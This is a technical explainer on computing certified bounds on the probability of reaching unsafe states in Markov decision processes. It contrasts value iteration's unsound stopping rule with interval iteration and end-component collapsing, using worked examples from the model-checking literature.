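# Sound value iteration and interval iteration: computing certified safe policies for Markov decision processes with known dynamics

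## Safe policies and the bounds that certify them

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that chooses actions whose outcomes are partly random. Engineers use MDPs to describe systems such as robots and communication protocols, and they often need to know how likely a system is to reach a state it should never enter. Interval iteration and sound value iteration are two algorithms that compute a lower and an upper bound on this probability. Value iteration, which is older and more popular, gives a single estimate with no guarantee of how close it is to the true probability, so the estimate alone is not enough to show that a system is safe.

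### States, policies and risk

An MDP consists of a finite set of states, a set of available actions in each state and, for each state and action, a probability for every possible next state. A policy, also called a scheduler or strategy, is a rule that picks an action based on the history so far. Fixing a policy leaves a Markov chain, a process with no choices left to make, in which every event of interest has a definite probability. The reachability probability of a set of states is the probability that the process ever enters that set, after any number of steps.

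Safety comes in when somebody labels certain states as unsafe. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assign to each state $s$ the smallest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s$. This is the minimal risk of $s$, written $\beta^*(s)$. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of its successors:

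$$\beta^*(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe,} \\ \min_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\beta^*(s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The second line averages the risk of the possible next states for each action and takes the lowest average. The Bellman operator applies this calculation to a whole vector of values, one per state. Minimal risk is its least fixed point, meaning the smallest vector that the operator leaves unchanged. The example below shows why "least" matters.

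A requirement to avoid certain states can also express rules about the order of events. For example, "never open valve B before closing valve A" becomes a rule about states once the state also records whether valve A is closed. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe the general method, which combines the MDP with a small automaton that keeps track of the rule.

### What a model checker takes in and returns

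A probabilistic model checker is a program that does these calculations for models far too large to solve by hand. The user supplies a full model, with every state, action and transition probability, and a property in a formal language, such as "reach an unsafe state with probability at most 0.01". The model is usually written as a short program that the tool expands. The tool then reports whether the property holds, unless it runs out of time or memory. The user can also leave out the limit and ask for the probability itself, and a policy that achieves it.

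For an MDP, the property also depends on who makes the choices. A designer who controls the agent wants to know whether some policy keeps the risk below 0.01, which requires the minimum risk over policies. Someone analysing a network may not control the order in which messages arrive, so they need the property to hold under every policy, which requires the maximum. Most of what follows concerns the designer's question.

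PRISM is a free probabilistic model checker. Users write the model in PRISM's modelling language and the property in temporal logic. Its development began in Birmingham in 1998, and slides from PRISM (2024) list twelve types of model and more than 400 case studies. Storm is a newer tool, open source since 2017, that reads PRISM's language and several others. Its developers built it so that researchers can easily swap one numerical method for another.

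### A five-state example

Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, use a model that is small enough to solve on paper and still gives the tools trouble. It has five states, $s_0$ to $s_4$, and the process starts in $s_0$. With the action that they call α, the transitions are these:

| From | To, with probability |
|---|---|
| $s_0$ (action α) | $s_1$: 0.01; back to $s_0$: 0.99 |
| $s_1$ | $s_2$: 0.01; back to $s_0$: 0.99 |
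| $s_2$ | $s_4$: 0.3; $s_3$: 0.1; back to $s_0$: 0.6 |

The process never leaves $s_3$ or $s_4$ once it gets there. Quatmann and Katoen ask for the probability of reaching $s_4$. This becomes a safety problem if $s_3$ is treated as the unsafe state and $s_4$ as a safe finish.

Write $r_0$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the risk from the first three states. The row for $s_0$ gives $r_0 = 0.01\,r_1 + 0.99\,r_0$, which simplifies to $r_0 = r_1$. The row for $s_1$ gives $r_1 = 0.01\,r_2 + 0.99\,r_0$, and since $r_0 = r_1$ this means that $r_2$ has the same value too. Call it $r$. The row for $s_2$ then reads

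$$r = 0.1 \cdot 1 + 0.3 \cdot 0 + 0.6\,r,$$

so $0.4\,r = 0.1$ and $r = 0.25$. The same steps for the safe finish give $g = 0.3 + 0.6\,g$, hence $g = 0.75$. There is also a quicker way to see it. Only $s_2$ has an exit to $s_3$ or $s_4$, the process is certain to take one of the exits eventually, and the odds between them are 1 to 3.

The small probabilities do not affect this answer, but they make the process take much longer. Getting from $s_0$ to $s_2$ requires two successes in a row, each with probability 0.01, and most visits to $s_2$ end with a return to the start. A similar calculation gives an average run length of about 25,000 steps. Such long runs make the example difficult for an algorithm that looks ahead one step at a time.

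The example also shows why risk should not be discounted. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies whatever happens $n$ steps from now by $\gamma^n$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that the distant future counts for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted risk at $s_0$ is about 0.001, even though one run in four ends in the unsafe state. Verification therefore works without discounting. As *The revised practitioner’s guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) explains, each application of the Bellman operator with a discount is guaranteed to shrink the distance to the true values by at least a fixed factor. Without a discount, this guarantee is lost, and it is much harder to know when to stop.

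So far the agent has had no choice of action. Quatmann and Katoen's model has a second action at $s_0$, called β (unrelated to the function $\beta^*$), which makes $s_3$ more likely. As an example with made-up numbers, let β lead directly to $s_2$ or $s_3$ with probability 0.5 each. An agent that always uses β finishes in about two steps on average. Its risk solves $r_0 = 0.5 + 0.5\,(0.1 + 0.6\,r_0)$, which gives $r_0 = 0.55/0.7$, or about 0.79. The slow action has a lower risk, 0.25, which is therefore the minimal risk at $s_0$.

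Neither of these two policies needs memory. For the smallest or largest reachability probability, there is always a best policy that looks only at the current state. History becomes useful when the agent has a second aim, such as to finish quickly while keeping its risk within a limit of 0.5. It could use α for some number of steps and then switch to β, which brings the risk somewhere between 0.25 and 0.79, but it would have to count steps. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues allow policies with memory because an agent that maximises a discounted reward under a limit on undiscounted risk may have no optimal policy without it.

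### Why the least fixed point

The hand calculation used the fact that the risk at $s_4$ is 0, which does not follow from the Bellman equation alone. The process stays in $s_4$ forever, so the equation for that state is $\beta^*(s_4) = \beta^*(s_4)$, which any number satisfies. If the value at $s_4$ is $c$, the other three states have value $0.25 + 0.75\,c$. Every $c$ from 0 to 1 gives a fixed point, and $c = 1$ gives the all-ones vector, in which disaster is certain from every state. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues stress in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) that this vector is a fixed point for every MDP. The true probabilities are the smallest solution, which here has $c = 0$.

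Larger traps also exist. For example, suppose a robot moves between two rooms, A and B. From A it can only walk to B. From B it can walk back to A or take the stairs, which lead to a safe exit or a fall with probability 0.5 each. Rooms A and B form an end component, which is a set of states in which some policy can remain forever (here, the policy of always walking back). The robot's minimal risk is 0 because it can walk between the rooms forever. But the Bellman equation only requires $x(A) = x(B)$ and $x(B) = \min(x(A), 0.5)$, which any common value from 0 to 0.5 satisfies.

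For minimal risk, the repair is easy. The tool searches the transition graph, without any arithmetic, for the states from which some policy avoids the unsafe states with certainty, and sets their risk to 0. Chatterjee and colleagues restate a textbook result that the equation then has exactly one solution. For the robot's largest probability of a safe exit, the equation becomes $x(B) = \max(x(A), 0.5)$. Any value from 0.5 to 1 solves it if both rooms share that value, although the true probability is 0.5. Setting states with no chance of a safe exit to 0 doesn't help, because both rooms have a positive chance. An algorithm that starts at 1 and works downwards will therefore stay at 1, a problem that interval iteration had to solve.

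### Which way a bound must point

Suppose the limit on risk is 0.2 and the system is the five-state example, whose minimal risk is 0.25. No policy can meet the limit. An algorithm that approaches the minimal risk from below might still stop at 0.19, and a user who takes 0.19 as the answer will wrongly conclude that a safe policy exists. Although 0.19 is a correct lower bound, a lower bound under the limit doesn't show whether the limit can be met, because the true value could be on either side of the limit.

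Certifying safety requires an upper bound on risk. If an algorithm proves that the minimal risk at the start is at most 0.26, and the limit is 0.3, then some policy meets the limit. Certifying a particular policy requires an upper bound on that policy's own risk, which may exceed the minimum. A lower bound can only show that no policy meets the limit, as when the minimal risk is at least 0.24 and the limit is 0.2. If the limit falls between the two bounds, the algorithm must keep computing until the gap is small enough to decide. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' main complaint against value iteration is that it gives a lower bound on $\beta^*$, while the shield they build around a learning agent requires an upper bound.

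The bounds swap roles when the property is about reaching a goal. If the requirement is to reach $s_4$ with probability at least 0.7, a lower bound of 0.72 proves that some policy achieves it, and an upper bound of 0.69 would prove that none does. An algorithm that underestimates the probability is then merely pessimistic. Much of the literature on these algorithms, including Quatmann and Katoen's paper, explains them using the maximal probability of reaching a goal, so a reader who cares about safety has to swap the roles of the bounds.

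Upper bounds on risk are easy to check. Chatterjee and colleagues show that if the Bellman operator does not increase a vector at any state, then the vector lies at or above the true probabilities everywhere. Such a vector is called an inductive upper bound. In the example, suppose the vector is 0.3 at $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$, 1 at $s_3$ and 0 at $s_4$. Applying the operator once leaves $s_0$ and $s_1$ at 0.3 and lowers $s_2$ to $0.1 + 0.6 \cdot 0.3 = 0.28$. No value increases, so 0.3 is a valid upper bound on the minimal risk at $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$.

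The corresponding argument for lower bounds fails. A vector that the operator does not decrease may still lie above the true risk. For example, the operator leaves the all-ones vector unchanged, but 1 is not a lower bound on 0.25. Proving lower bounds this way also requires knowing which states have zero risk. Upper bounds don't require this because the true risk is the operator's least fixed point, and upper bounds are what a safety guarantee needs.

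### Linear programming, policy iteration and value iteration

There are three standard ways to solve the Bellman equation. Linear programming turns it into an optimisation problem with one variable per state. For minimal risk, the program maximises the sum of the variables while requiring that no variable exceed the average that any of its state's actions would give. In the example these requirements are

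$$x_0 \le 0.01\,x_1 + 0.99\,x_0, \quad x_0 \le 0.5 + 0.5\,x_2, \quad x_1 \le 0.01\,x_2 + 0.99\,x_0, \quad x_2 \le 0.1 + 0.6\,x_0,$$

with the value of $s_3$ set to 1 and that of $s_4$ to 0. The largest values that satisfy all of them are 0.25 for each variable, exactly the minimal risk. Linear programming is the only one of the three methods with a guarantee of polynomial running time.

Policy iteration starts from an arbitrary policy, solves the resulting Markov chain, and then checks every state for an action that would do better given the values it has just found. When no state has such an action, the policy is optimal. In the example, the policy "always β" has values of about 0.7857 at $s_0$ and 0.7836 at $s_1$. With these values, switching to α at $s_0$ would also give 0.7857 to four digits, but α is better by about 0.00002. Policy iteration therefore makes the switch, solves the new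 chain and gets a value of 0.25.

If the routine that solves the Markov chain is accurate only to 0.0001, its error may hide this small improvement, and policy iteration then stops with a risk of 0.79 when 0.25 was available. Hartmanns and colleagues prove more generally that policy iteration using a solver with error ε can end up wrong by more than ε. They also designed a family of chain-shaped models to be hard for linear programming, and every floating-point solver they tried returned a wrong answer once the chains were long enough. So although both methods are exact in theory, neither is an easy way to get guaranteed results.

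Value iteration applies the Bellman operator repeatedly to a starting vector. It is often preferred for large models because each round needs only a single pass over the transitions. Policy iteration has to solve a system of equations each round, and a 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, says the running time of that step can grow with the cube of the number of states. Hartmanns and colleagues tested the methods on 80 problems with a limit of 15 minutes each. Storm's plain value iteration solved 74 correctly, while the best linear programming solver managed 47. Other methods won on some individual problems, and Hartmanns and colleagues conclude that no single algorithm is best for everything. There is still interest in the alternatives, and PRISM added an option to solve MDPs by linear programming in version 4.11, released in October 2026.

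For minimal risk, value iteration starts with 1 at the unsafe states and 0 everywhere else. After $k$ rounds, the entry for a state is the smallest probability of reaching an unsafe state within $k$ steps. In the example, the entry for $s_0$ is 0.00001 after three rounds. It then rises slowly towards 0.25 and never exceeds it, so every entry is a lower bound on the minimal risk. The usual stopping rule does not guarantee how close the entry is to the true value.

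## Value iteration before 2014 and its faulty stopping rule

*Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) traces value iteration to Bellman's work of 1957, long before the model checkers that use it. Before 2014, these tools ran the algorithm soundly but had no sound way to decide when to stop it.

### What the vector holds after k rounds

The starting vector of ones and zeros gives the probability of reaching an unsafe state in zero steps. Suppose that after $k$ rounds each entry is the smallest probability of reaching an unsafe state within $k$ steps. The next round averages these entries over the possible next states for each action and takes the lowest average. This adds one step, so the new entries are correct for $k+1$ steps. Haddad and Monmege (2016) give the full induction in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, and their proof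 also constructs a policy that attains each value.

Extra steps give the process more chances to reach an unsafe state, so the entries never fall from one round to the next. In a finite MDP they converge to the minimal risk, as *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) states. But they may need infinitely many rounds to reach it, so a tool may have to stop before they do.

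The usual rule was to stop when two successive vectors differed by less than a threshold ε at every state. PRISM has an absolute version, which compares the change itself with ε, and a relative version, which first divides the change by the new value. Quatmann and Katoen describe ε as the "desired accuracy". A user who sets ε to 0.000001 would naturally expect an answer that is wrong by at most about 0.000001, but the rule guarantees only that the last iteration changed the values little.

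### The rule on the running example

In the five-state example, the minimal risk at $s_0$ is 0.25. A run takes about 25,000 steps on average. At almost any moment, an unfinished run faces the same probabilities as at the start, so about one unfinished run in 25,000 ends at each step. A quarter of unfinished runs eventually reach the unsafe state, so the gap between the current entry for $s_0$ and 0.25 is a quarter of the probability that the run is still going. Each round therefore multiplies the gap by about $1 - 0.0000396$.

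The change in a round is the part of the gap that the round removes:

$$\text{change} \approx 0.0000396 \times \text{gap}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{gap} \approx \frac{\text{change}}{0.0000396}.$$

When the change has fallen to 0.000001, the gap is still about 0.025, or 25,000 times the threshold. The absolute rule gives these results for the risk at $s_0$:

| Threshold ε | Rounds until the rule stops | Reported risk | Error |
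|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 3 | 0.00001 | 0.25 |
| $10^{-6}$ | about 58,000 | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| $10^{-8}$ | about 174,000 | 0.2497 | 0.00025 |

The first row shows the worst result. The largest change is 0.1 in round one, at $s_2$, 0.001 in round two, at $s_1$, and 0.00001 in round three, at $s_0$. This last change is below $10^{-4}$, so the algorithm stops and reports a risk of one in 100,000 when the true risk is one in four.

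Quatmann and Katoen used PRISM and Storm to compute the probability of reaching the safe finish, $s_4$, in this model. The true value is 0.75. With an absolute threshold of $10^{-6}$, both tools returned 0.7248, which matches the calculation above ($0.75 - 0.0252 = 0.7248$). With $10^{-8}$, the answer improved to 0.7497. The four-digit agreement between two independent tools was no reassurance, because both used the same stopping rule.

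Underestimating the probability of a safe finish is merely cautious, but underestimating the risk is dangerous. Suppose the limit on risk is 0.23. The tool stops at 0.225 and reports that the limit is met, although no policy has a risk below 0.25. The figure 0.225 is only the risk within the first 58,000 steps. It leaves out whatever happens after that in the roughly one tenth of runs that last longer.

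The relative version does somewhat better here. Probabilities are at most 1, so dividing the change by the value never makes it smaller, and the algorithm runs at least as long. With a threshold of $10^{-6}$, it would stop at about 0.244. This correctly rejects a limit of 0.23, but a limit of 0.245 still passes.

### Why the rule works with discounting

A stopping rule based on the change between rounds can be sound when the future is discounted. Let $T$ be the Bellman operator with discount factor $\gamma < 1$, and let $\lVert u - v \rVert$ be the largest difference between two vectors at any state. If $u$ and $v$ differ by at most $D$ at every state, then their averages over next states also differ by at most $D$. Discounting reduces this bound to $\gamma D$, and picking the best action can't increase it. So $T$ reduces the distance between any two vectors to at most $\gamma$ times its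 previous value.

Now let $v^*$ be the true value vector, which $T$ leaves unchanged, and let $v_k$ be the vector after $k$ rounds. Going from $v^*$ to $v_k$ by way of $v_{k+1}$ gives

$$\lVert v^* - v_k \rVert \;\le\; \lVert v^* - v_{k+1} \rVert + \lVert v_{k+1} - v_k \rVert \;\le\; \gamma\,\lVert v^* - v_k \rVert + \lVert v_{k+1} - v_k \rVert .$$

Collecting the error terms on the left and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives

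$$\lVert v^* - v_k \rVert \;\le\; \frac{\lVert v_{k+1} - v_k \rVert}{1-\gamma}.$$

The error is therefore at most the last change times a factor that the user knows in advance. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, states the result as a stopping rule: a change of at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ guarantees an error of at most $\varepsilon$. He also bounds the number of rounds needed, by

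$$\left\lfloor \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\log\frac{\lVert v_1 - v_0 \rVert}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)} \right\rfloor + 1 .$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the threshold for the change is $10^{-8}$. If the first round changes no entry by more than 1, the algorithm needs at most 1,843 rounds.

"Never reach an unsafe state" is an undiscounted requirement, so $\gamma = 1$. The first chain of inequalities still holds, but the error now has the same weight on both sides and cancels. This leaves only that the change is at least 0, which is true of any two vectors. We can no longer divide by $1 - \gamma$ to bound the error, because $1 - \gamma$ is zero.

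Setting $\gamma$ just below 1 doesn't fix the rule. In the running example, the discounted risk comes within 1% of 0.25 only when $1-\gamma$ is about $4 \times 10^{-7}$, and the error bound is then 2.5 million times the last change. To choose such a $\gamma$, the user would also have to know that runs last about 25,000 steps.

The running example still has a factor by which the gap shrinks, and dividing the change by 0.0000396 gives the right error. But that number came from analysing the whole model, so a tool does not have it when it starts. Researchers are still studying more general rules. *Value iteration with stopping criterion* (2026) lets the threshold depend on the state, the round and the discount factor, including $\gamma = 1$. Even then, a proof is needed that the algorithm eventually meets the threshold, and the paper gives conditions on the threshold for this purpose.

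### What tool authors knew

Hartmanns (2021) reports in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* that model checkers used the change-based rule for roughly a decade before 2014. Wimmer and colleagues mentioned its weakness in 2008, but Hartmanns notes that they did so in a more general setting and gave neither a concrete counterexample nor a remedy designed for probabilistic model checking. Haddad and Monmege also credit an earlier tutorial, probably the one that PRISM's developers helped write in 2011, with pointing out that neither version of the rule gives any guarantee. At least some of the tools' developers therefore seem to have known about the problem.

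The rule may have survived partly because it does little harm on models that finish quickly. The conference slides *Reachability in MDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2014) include a small MDP where the algorithm stops at 0.7978, once all changes are below 0.001. Solving the model's equations gives exactly 0.8. The error is about twice the threshold, which is more than promised but would rarely matter.

Their second example is much harder. It is a Markov chain with states numbered from 0 to $2n$. It starts in the middle, at state $n$, and from there moves one place left or right with probability 0.5 each. From any other state between the two ends, it moves one place further out with probability 0.5 and otherwise returns to the middle. It stays forever at whichever end it reaches. By symmetry, the probability of ending at state 0 is exactly 1/2.

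Value iteration starts with the value 1 at state 0. After one round, state 1 has the value 1/2. After two rounds state 2 has 1/4, after three rounds state 3 has 1/8, and so on towards the middle. No other values change during these rounds. State $n$ gets its first non-zero value, $1/2^n$, in round $n$. If ε is $1/2^n$, the algorithm stops after that round.

Haddad and Monmege tried this in PRISM with $n = 10$ and a threshold of 0.001. The absolute rule stopped after 10 rounds and returned 0.000977. The relative rule stopped after 780 rounds and returned 0.198, still less than half the true value. In both cases PRISM reported convergence without a warning.

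If state 0 is the unsafe state, the absolute rule gives a risk of less than one in a thousand when the true risk is one half. A smaller ε does not solve the problem in general, because the rule fails again on a slightly longer chain. For $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, 41 states are enough. The relative rule also fails on longer chains. With $n = 20$ and a threshold of 0.001, it would stop at about 0.0003.

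Comparing two runs with different thresholds exposes the error only in some models. It would have helped on Quatmann and Katoen's model, because 0.7248 and 0.7497 are visibly different. On the chain with $n = 20$, the absolute rule stops after 10 rounds with a threshold of $10^{-3}$ and after 17 with $10^{-5}$. Neither run gets as far as the middle, so both return 0. Watching how fast the changes shrink doesn't reveal the error either, because the largest change halves in each of the first $n$ rounds, as it would in a model that converges quickly.

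In 2014, Haddad and Monmege raised three issues with value iteration. The first two were open problems, since nobody yet knew a stopping rule with a guaranteed error bound or how fast the values converge. The third was how to obtain exact values at the end, for which a crude upper bound on the number of rounds was already known. To decide when to stop, they proposed a second sequence that approaches the true values from above. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) credits another group with independently finding the same kind of criterion.

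The old rule was slow to disappear. Hartmanns tested PRISM 4.7 in 2021 and found that it still used an unsound algorithm by default. The rule was also used for problems other than reachability. *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (Meggendorfer, 2023) shows that PRISM also stopped on the absolute change when computing the long-run share of time that a Markov chain spends in each state, and that the result can be arbitrarily wrong on a model with only four states.

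### How many rounds are enough

One way to make plain value iteration sound without changing it is to calculate in advance how many rounds guarantee the required accuracy and run them all. Haddad and Monmege derived such a number for their own algorithm and showed that it also applies to plain value iteration.

Say that a run is finished once it has reached an unsafe state or a state with zero risk. Let $I$ be a number of steps within which the process has some chance of finishing, from every state and under every policy. Such a number exists once the tool has merged the zero-risk states into one. Let $\eta$ be the smallest non-zero transition probability in the model. A path of $I$ steps has probability at least $\eta^I$, so in any $I$ steps an unfinished run finishes with at least that probability. The chance that it is still going after $nI$ steps is at most $(1-\eta^I)^n$. Only unfinished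 runs can add to the risk, so the gap after $nI$ rounds is no larger than this. To bring it down to $\varepsilon$, the algorithm needs at most

$$I \left\lceil \frac{\log \varepsilon}{\log (1-\eta^I)} \right\rceil$$

rounds. In the running example, $I = 3$ and $\eta = 0.01$, so $\eta^I$ is one in a million. For $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ the formula gives about 41 million rounds. About 314,000 would actually be enough, but it takes knowledge of the true shrinking factor to see that. The formula treats every transition on the way out as if it had the smallest probability in the model, and it counts only one path.

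By the same reasoning, adding $(1-\eta^I)^{\lfloor n/I \rfloor}$ to the lower bound after any number $n$ of rounds gives an upper bound. The usual rule stops after 58,000 rounds, when this term is still 0.98. Adding it to the lower bound of 0.225 gives an upper bound above 1, which is useless for a probability.

For exact answers the numbers are larger still. If all probabilities are fractions with denominators of at most $d$, then the true values are fractions too, with denominators that cannot exceed a known size. Once the error is small enough, only one such fraction is possible, and rounding finds it. An earlier paper had announced that $d^{8M}$ rounds are enough, where $M$ is the number of transitions, but according to Haddad and Monmege it gave no proof. They proved a bound of

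$$8N^3 \left\lceil (1/\eta)^N \log_2 d \right\rceil$$

for a model with $N$ states. For the running example with only the slow action α, the older bound is $10^{144}$ rounds and the newer one is about $7 \times 10^{13}$. That is an enormous improvement, and still far too many rounds for a model with five states.

Some models need exponentially many rounds, so no better proof could remove the exponential growth. In the chain from the 2014 talk, the average run takes about $3 \cdot 2^{n-1}$ steps, and value iteration needs on the order of that many rounds to get near 1/2. Adding one state on each side doubles the average run length. With $n = 50$, the chain has 101 states and the average run takes more than $10^{15}$ steps. For concurrent games, where two players choose their actions at the same time, *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games*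 (2025) cites an even larger worst-case bound, which is doubly exponential in the number of states.

Value iteration is popular because it converges far sooner on most practical models than these bounds suggest. Fixing the number of rounds in advance loses this advantage, because the tool must run them all even if the values settled long before. A useful stopping rule has to measure the error on the given model while the algorithm runs, which is impossible using only a sequence of values that rises from below.

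## Interval iteration, 2014 to 2017

Interval iteration runs value iteration twice, once from starting values that are too low and once from values that are too high. The true value of each state lies between the two results, so the error is at most the distance between them. Haddad and Monmege presented the algorithm in 2014. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues independently used the same idea that year in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, as part of a method that avoids building the whole model.

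Researchers in planning had used two-sided estimates since at least 2005, but their methods relied on discounting or on assumptions about the structure of the model. Verification required a version for arbitrary finite MDPs without discounting.

### The algorithm step by step

For minimal risk, interval iteration works as follows:

1. Search the transition graph for the states with risk 0 and fix their value at 0. Fix the value of every unsafe state at 1.
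2. Set up two vectors, $x_0$ and $y_0$. At all remaining states, $x_0$ is 0 and $y_0$ is 1.
3. Apply the Bellman operator to both vectors, which gives $x_1$ and $y_1$, then $x_2$ and $y_2$, and so on.
4. Stop when the two vectors differ by less than $2\varepsilon$ at every state.
5. Return the midpoint between the two values at each state.

The search in step 1 starts with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state where each available action has some chance of leading into the set, until no more states qualify. From any state in the final set, every policy has some chance of disaster. Every state outside the set has an action that is certain to stay outside, so a policy that always picks such an action has risk 0. In the five-state example, the search starts with $s_3$ and adds $s_2$, $s_1$ and $s_0$ in turn. Only $s_4$ is left out, so its value becomes 0.

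Quatmann and Katoen describe the algorithm as stopping when the two bounds are less than 2ε apart and returning their midpoint. The true value lies between the bounds, so the midpoint is wrong by less than ε. Haddad and Monmege's version stops at a distance of ε and returns both vectors. This is more useful for safety, because the midpoint can lie slightly below the true risk.

### Why both vectors remain valid bounds

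The proof requires only that the Bellman operator $B$ be monotone, meaning that if $u \le v$, then $B(u) \le B(v)$, where $\le$ compares vectors entry by entry. For each action, $B$ averages the entries with nonnegative weights, so larger entries can't give a smaller average. Taking the minimum over the actions also preserves the order.

The minimal risk $\beta^*$ is a fixed point, so $B(\beta^*) = \beta^*$. At the start, $x_0 \le \beta^* \le y_0$, because every risk is between 0 and 1. Applying $B$ to all three gives

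$$x_1 = B(x_0) \;\le\; B(\beta^*) = \beta^* \;\le\; B(y_0) = y_1 .$$

The same step leads from $x_1$ and $y_1$ to $x_2$ and $y_2$, and so on in every round. The user can therefore stop the algorithm at any time and still have correct bounds, provided the computer's arithmetic is exact.

The bounds also never get worse, because $B$ is monotone. Since $x_0$ is the smallest vector the algorithm allows, $x_0 \le x_1$. Applying $B$ to both sides gives $x_1 \le x_2$, and so on. Similarly, $y_0$ is the largest vector allowed, so the upper values never rise.

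The bounds would still be correct without the graph search, but they might never meet, and the algorithm would then run forever.

### The interval on the running example

Haddad and Monmege show that the upper vector $y_k$ gives the smallest probability of *not* reaching a zero-risk state within $k$ steps. In effect, an unfinished run counts as safe in the lower bound and as a disaster in the upper bound. If the agent has no choice of action, the distance between the bounds is exactly the probability that the run is still unfinished after $k$ steps.

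In the five-state example with only the slow action α, runs are long, so the bounds on the risk at $s_0$ close in slowly:

| Rounds | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.082 | 0.755 |
| about 58,000 | 0.225 | 0.326 |
| 100,000 | 0.245 | 0.264 |
| 200,000 | 0.2499 | 0.2503 |

With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the bounds are close enough after about 331,000 rounds. Quatmann and Katoen ran interval iteration on their version of the model in PRISM and Storm, and reported that both tools took roughly 300,000 rounds. Both answers were within $10^{-6}$ of the true value.

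The usual stopping rule ended plain value iteration at the third row, with nothing to indicate an error. The second vector gives an upper value of 0.326 there, which shows that the result is still uncertain by a tenth.

To guarantee its result, interval iteration needs almost six times as many rounds as the old rule allowed, and each round takes twice the work. Any method that only repeats backups would need most of these extra rounds, because the lower vector alone takes about 314,000 rounds to come within $10^{-6}$ of the true value. The upper vector adds only about 17,000 more.

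A user who only wants to know whether some policy keeps the risk within a given limit can often stop much earlier. If the limit is 0.3, the upper bound falls below it after about 68,000 rounds, which proves that such a policy exists. If the limit is 0.2, the lower bound exceeds it after about 41,000 rounds, which proves that none exists. The full run is needed only if the limit is very close to 0.25.

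Haddad and Monmege tested a prototype on their 21-state chain, where PRISM's value iteration had stopped far below the true value of 1/2. With a threshold of 0.001, the prototype took 10,548 rounds and returned the interval from 0.4995 to 0.5005.

They also point out that a user often needs only the value at the initial state, and the algorithm can then stop as soon as the interval there is narrow enough. In one of their examples, a chain of $n$ states, this takes $n-1$ rounds, while another state takes on the order of $n^2$ rounds to reach the same accuracy. That other state has little effect on the value at the initial state, because runs from the initial state rarely reach it.

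### Where the upper bound gets stuck

The upper bound can fail to come down for the robot that can walk back and forth between rooms A and B, or take the stairs from B. The robot's maximum probability of a safe exit is 0.5 from either room. Brázdil and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a two-state loop that has the same values.

The upper vector starts at 1 in both rooms, and the first round gives

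$$y_1(A) = y_0(B) = 1, \qquad y_1(B) = \max\big(y_0(A),\; 0.5\big) = \max(1,\, 0.5) = 1 .$$

The upper values have not changed, so they will not change in later rounds either. Room A has the value 1 because B does, and B has the value 1 because the robot could walk back to A. This circularity does not affect the lower vector, which reaches 0.5 in both rooms after two rounds. The interval then stays at $[0.5, 1]$ forever.

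The same thing happens in any end component, a set of states in which some policy can remain forever, unless the tool has already fixed its value. Each state has an action that is certain to lead to another state in the set. If every state in the set has the value 1, this action also has the value 1, the maximum. The Bellman equation therefore has several solutions, and an algorithm that starts from above stops at the largest.

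The error can also spread to states outside the loop. In an example by Haddad and Monmege, a state leads to the goal with probability 0.2, to a two-state loop with probability 0.5 and to a dead end with probability 0.3. The loop's true value is 0.5, so the state's is $0.2 + 0.5 \cdot 0.5 = 0.45$. If the loop's upper bound is stuck at 1, the state's upper bound is stuck at 0.7. According to Haddad and Monmege, one standard reference on model checking contains an incorrect statement about the uniqueness of the solution.

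### Collapsing end components

The solution is to merge each end component into a single state. The merged state keeps only the actions that have some chance of leaving the component. If a component has no way out and does not contain the goal, it becomes a dead end with value 0.

In the robot example, rooms A and B become one state. Walking between the rooms is no longer an action, so the only remaining action is taking the stairs. Its value is $0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot 0 = 0.5$, and both bounds reach this value after one round.

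This does not change the true values. Inside an end component, an agent can get from any state to any other with certainty, so it can use every exit no matter where it enters. All states in the component therefore have the same maximum probability of reaching the goal. The agent could also stay inside forever, but that would not help it reach a goal outside.

To find the end components, a tool starts with the whole model and deletes every action that may leave the current set of states. It then splits the set into strongly connected parts, groups of states that can all reach one another through the remaining actions. It repeats both steps on each part until nothing changes. The procedure takes polynomial time and, like the search for zero-risk states, uses only the transition graph.

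After the collapse, the only end components left are the goal and the dead end, so every run is certain to end in one of them under every policy. Haddad and Monmege prove that the Bellman equation then has exactly one solution. The lower and upper vectors both converge to a solution, so they converge to the same one.

A policy for the collapsed model still has to work in the original model. The robot can't take the stairs from room A, so it has to walk to B first. In general, the agent can choose at random among the actions that stay inside the component until it reaches the state with the chosen exit. Brázdil and colleagues use this fact in their algorithm for models with unknown probabilities.

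### Why minimal risk needs no collapse

For minimal risk, no end components need to be collapsed after the graph search in step 1. An agent can stay forever in any end component that has no unsafe states, so the search sets the risk of all its states to 0.

The robot example shows why this step is still necessary. Suppose a tool computes the minimal risk of a fall without the graph search. The upper vector starts at 1 in both rooms. At B, the stairs have a risk of 0.5, so the first round lowers B to $\min(1, 0.5) = 0.5$, and the second round lowers A to 0.5 as well. After that, walking back and taking the stairs both have the value 0.5 at B, so the upper bound stays at 0.5. This bound is correct, since the true risk is 0, but it is too high to certify a limit of 0.1. With the graph search, both rooms have the value 0 from the start.

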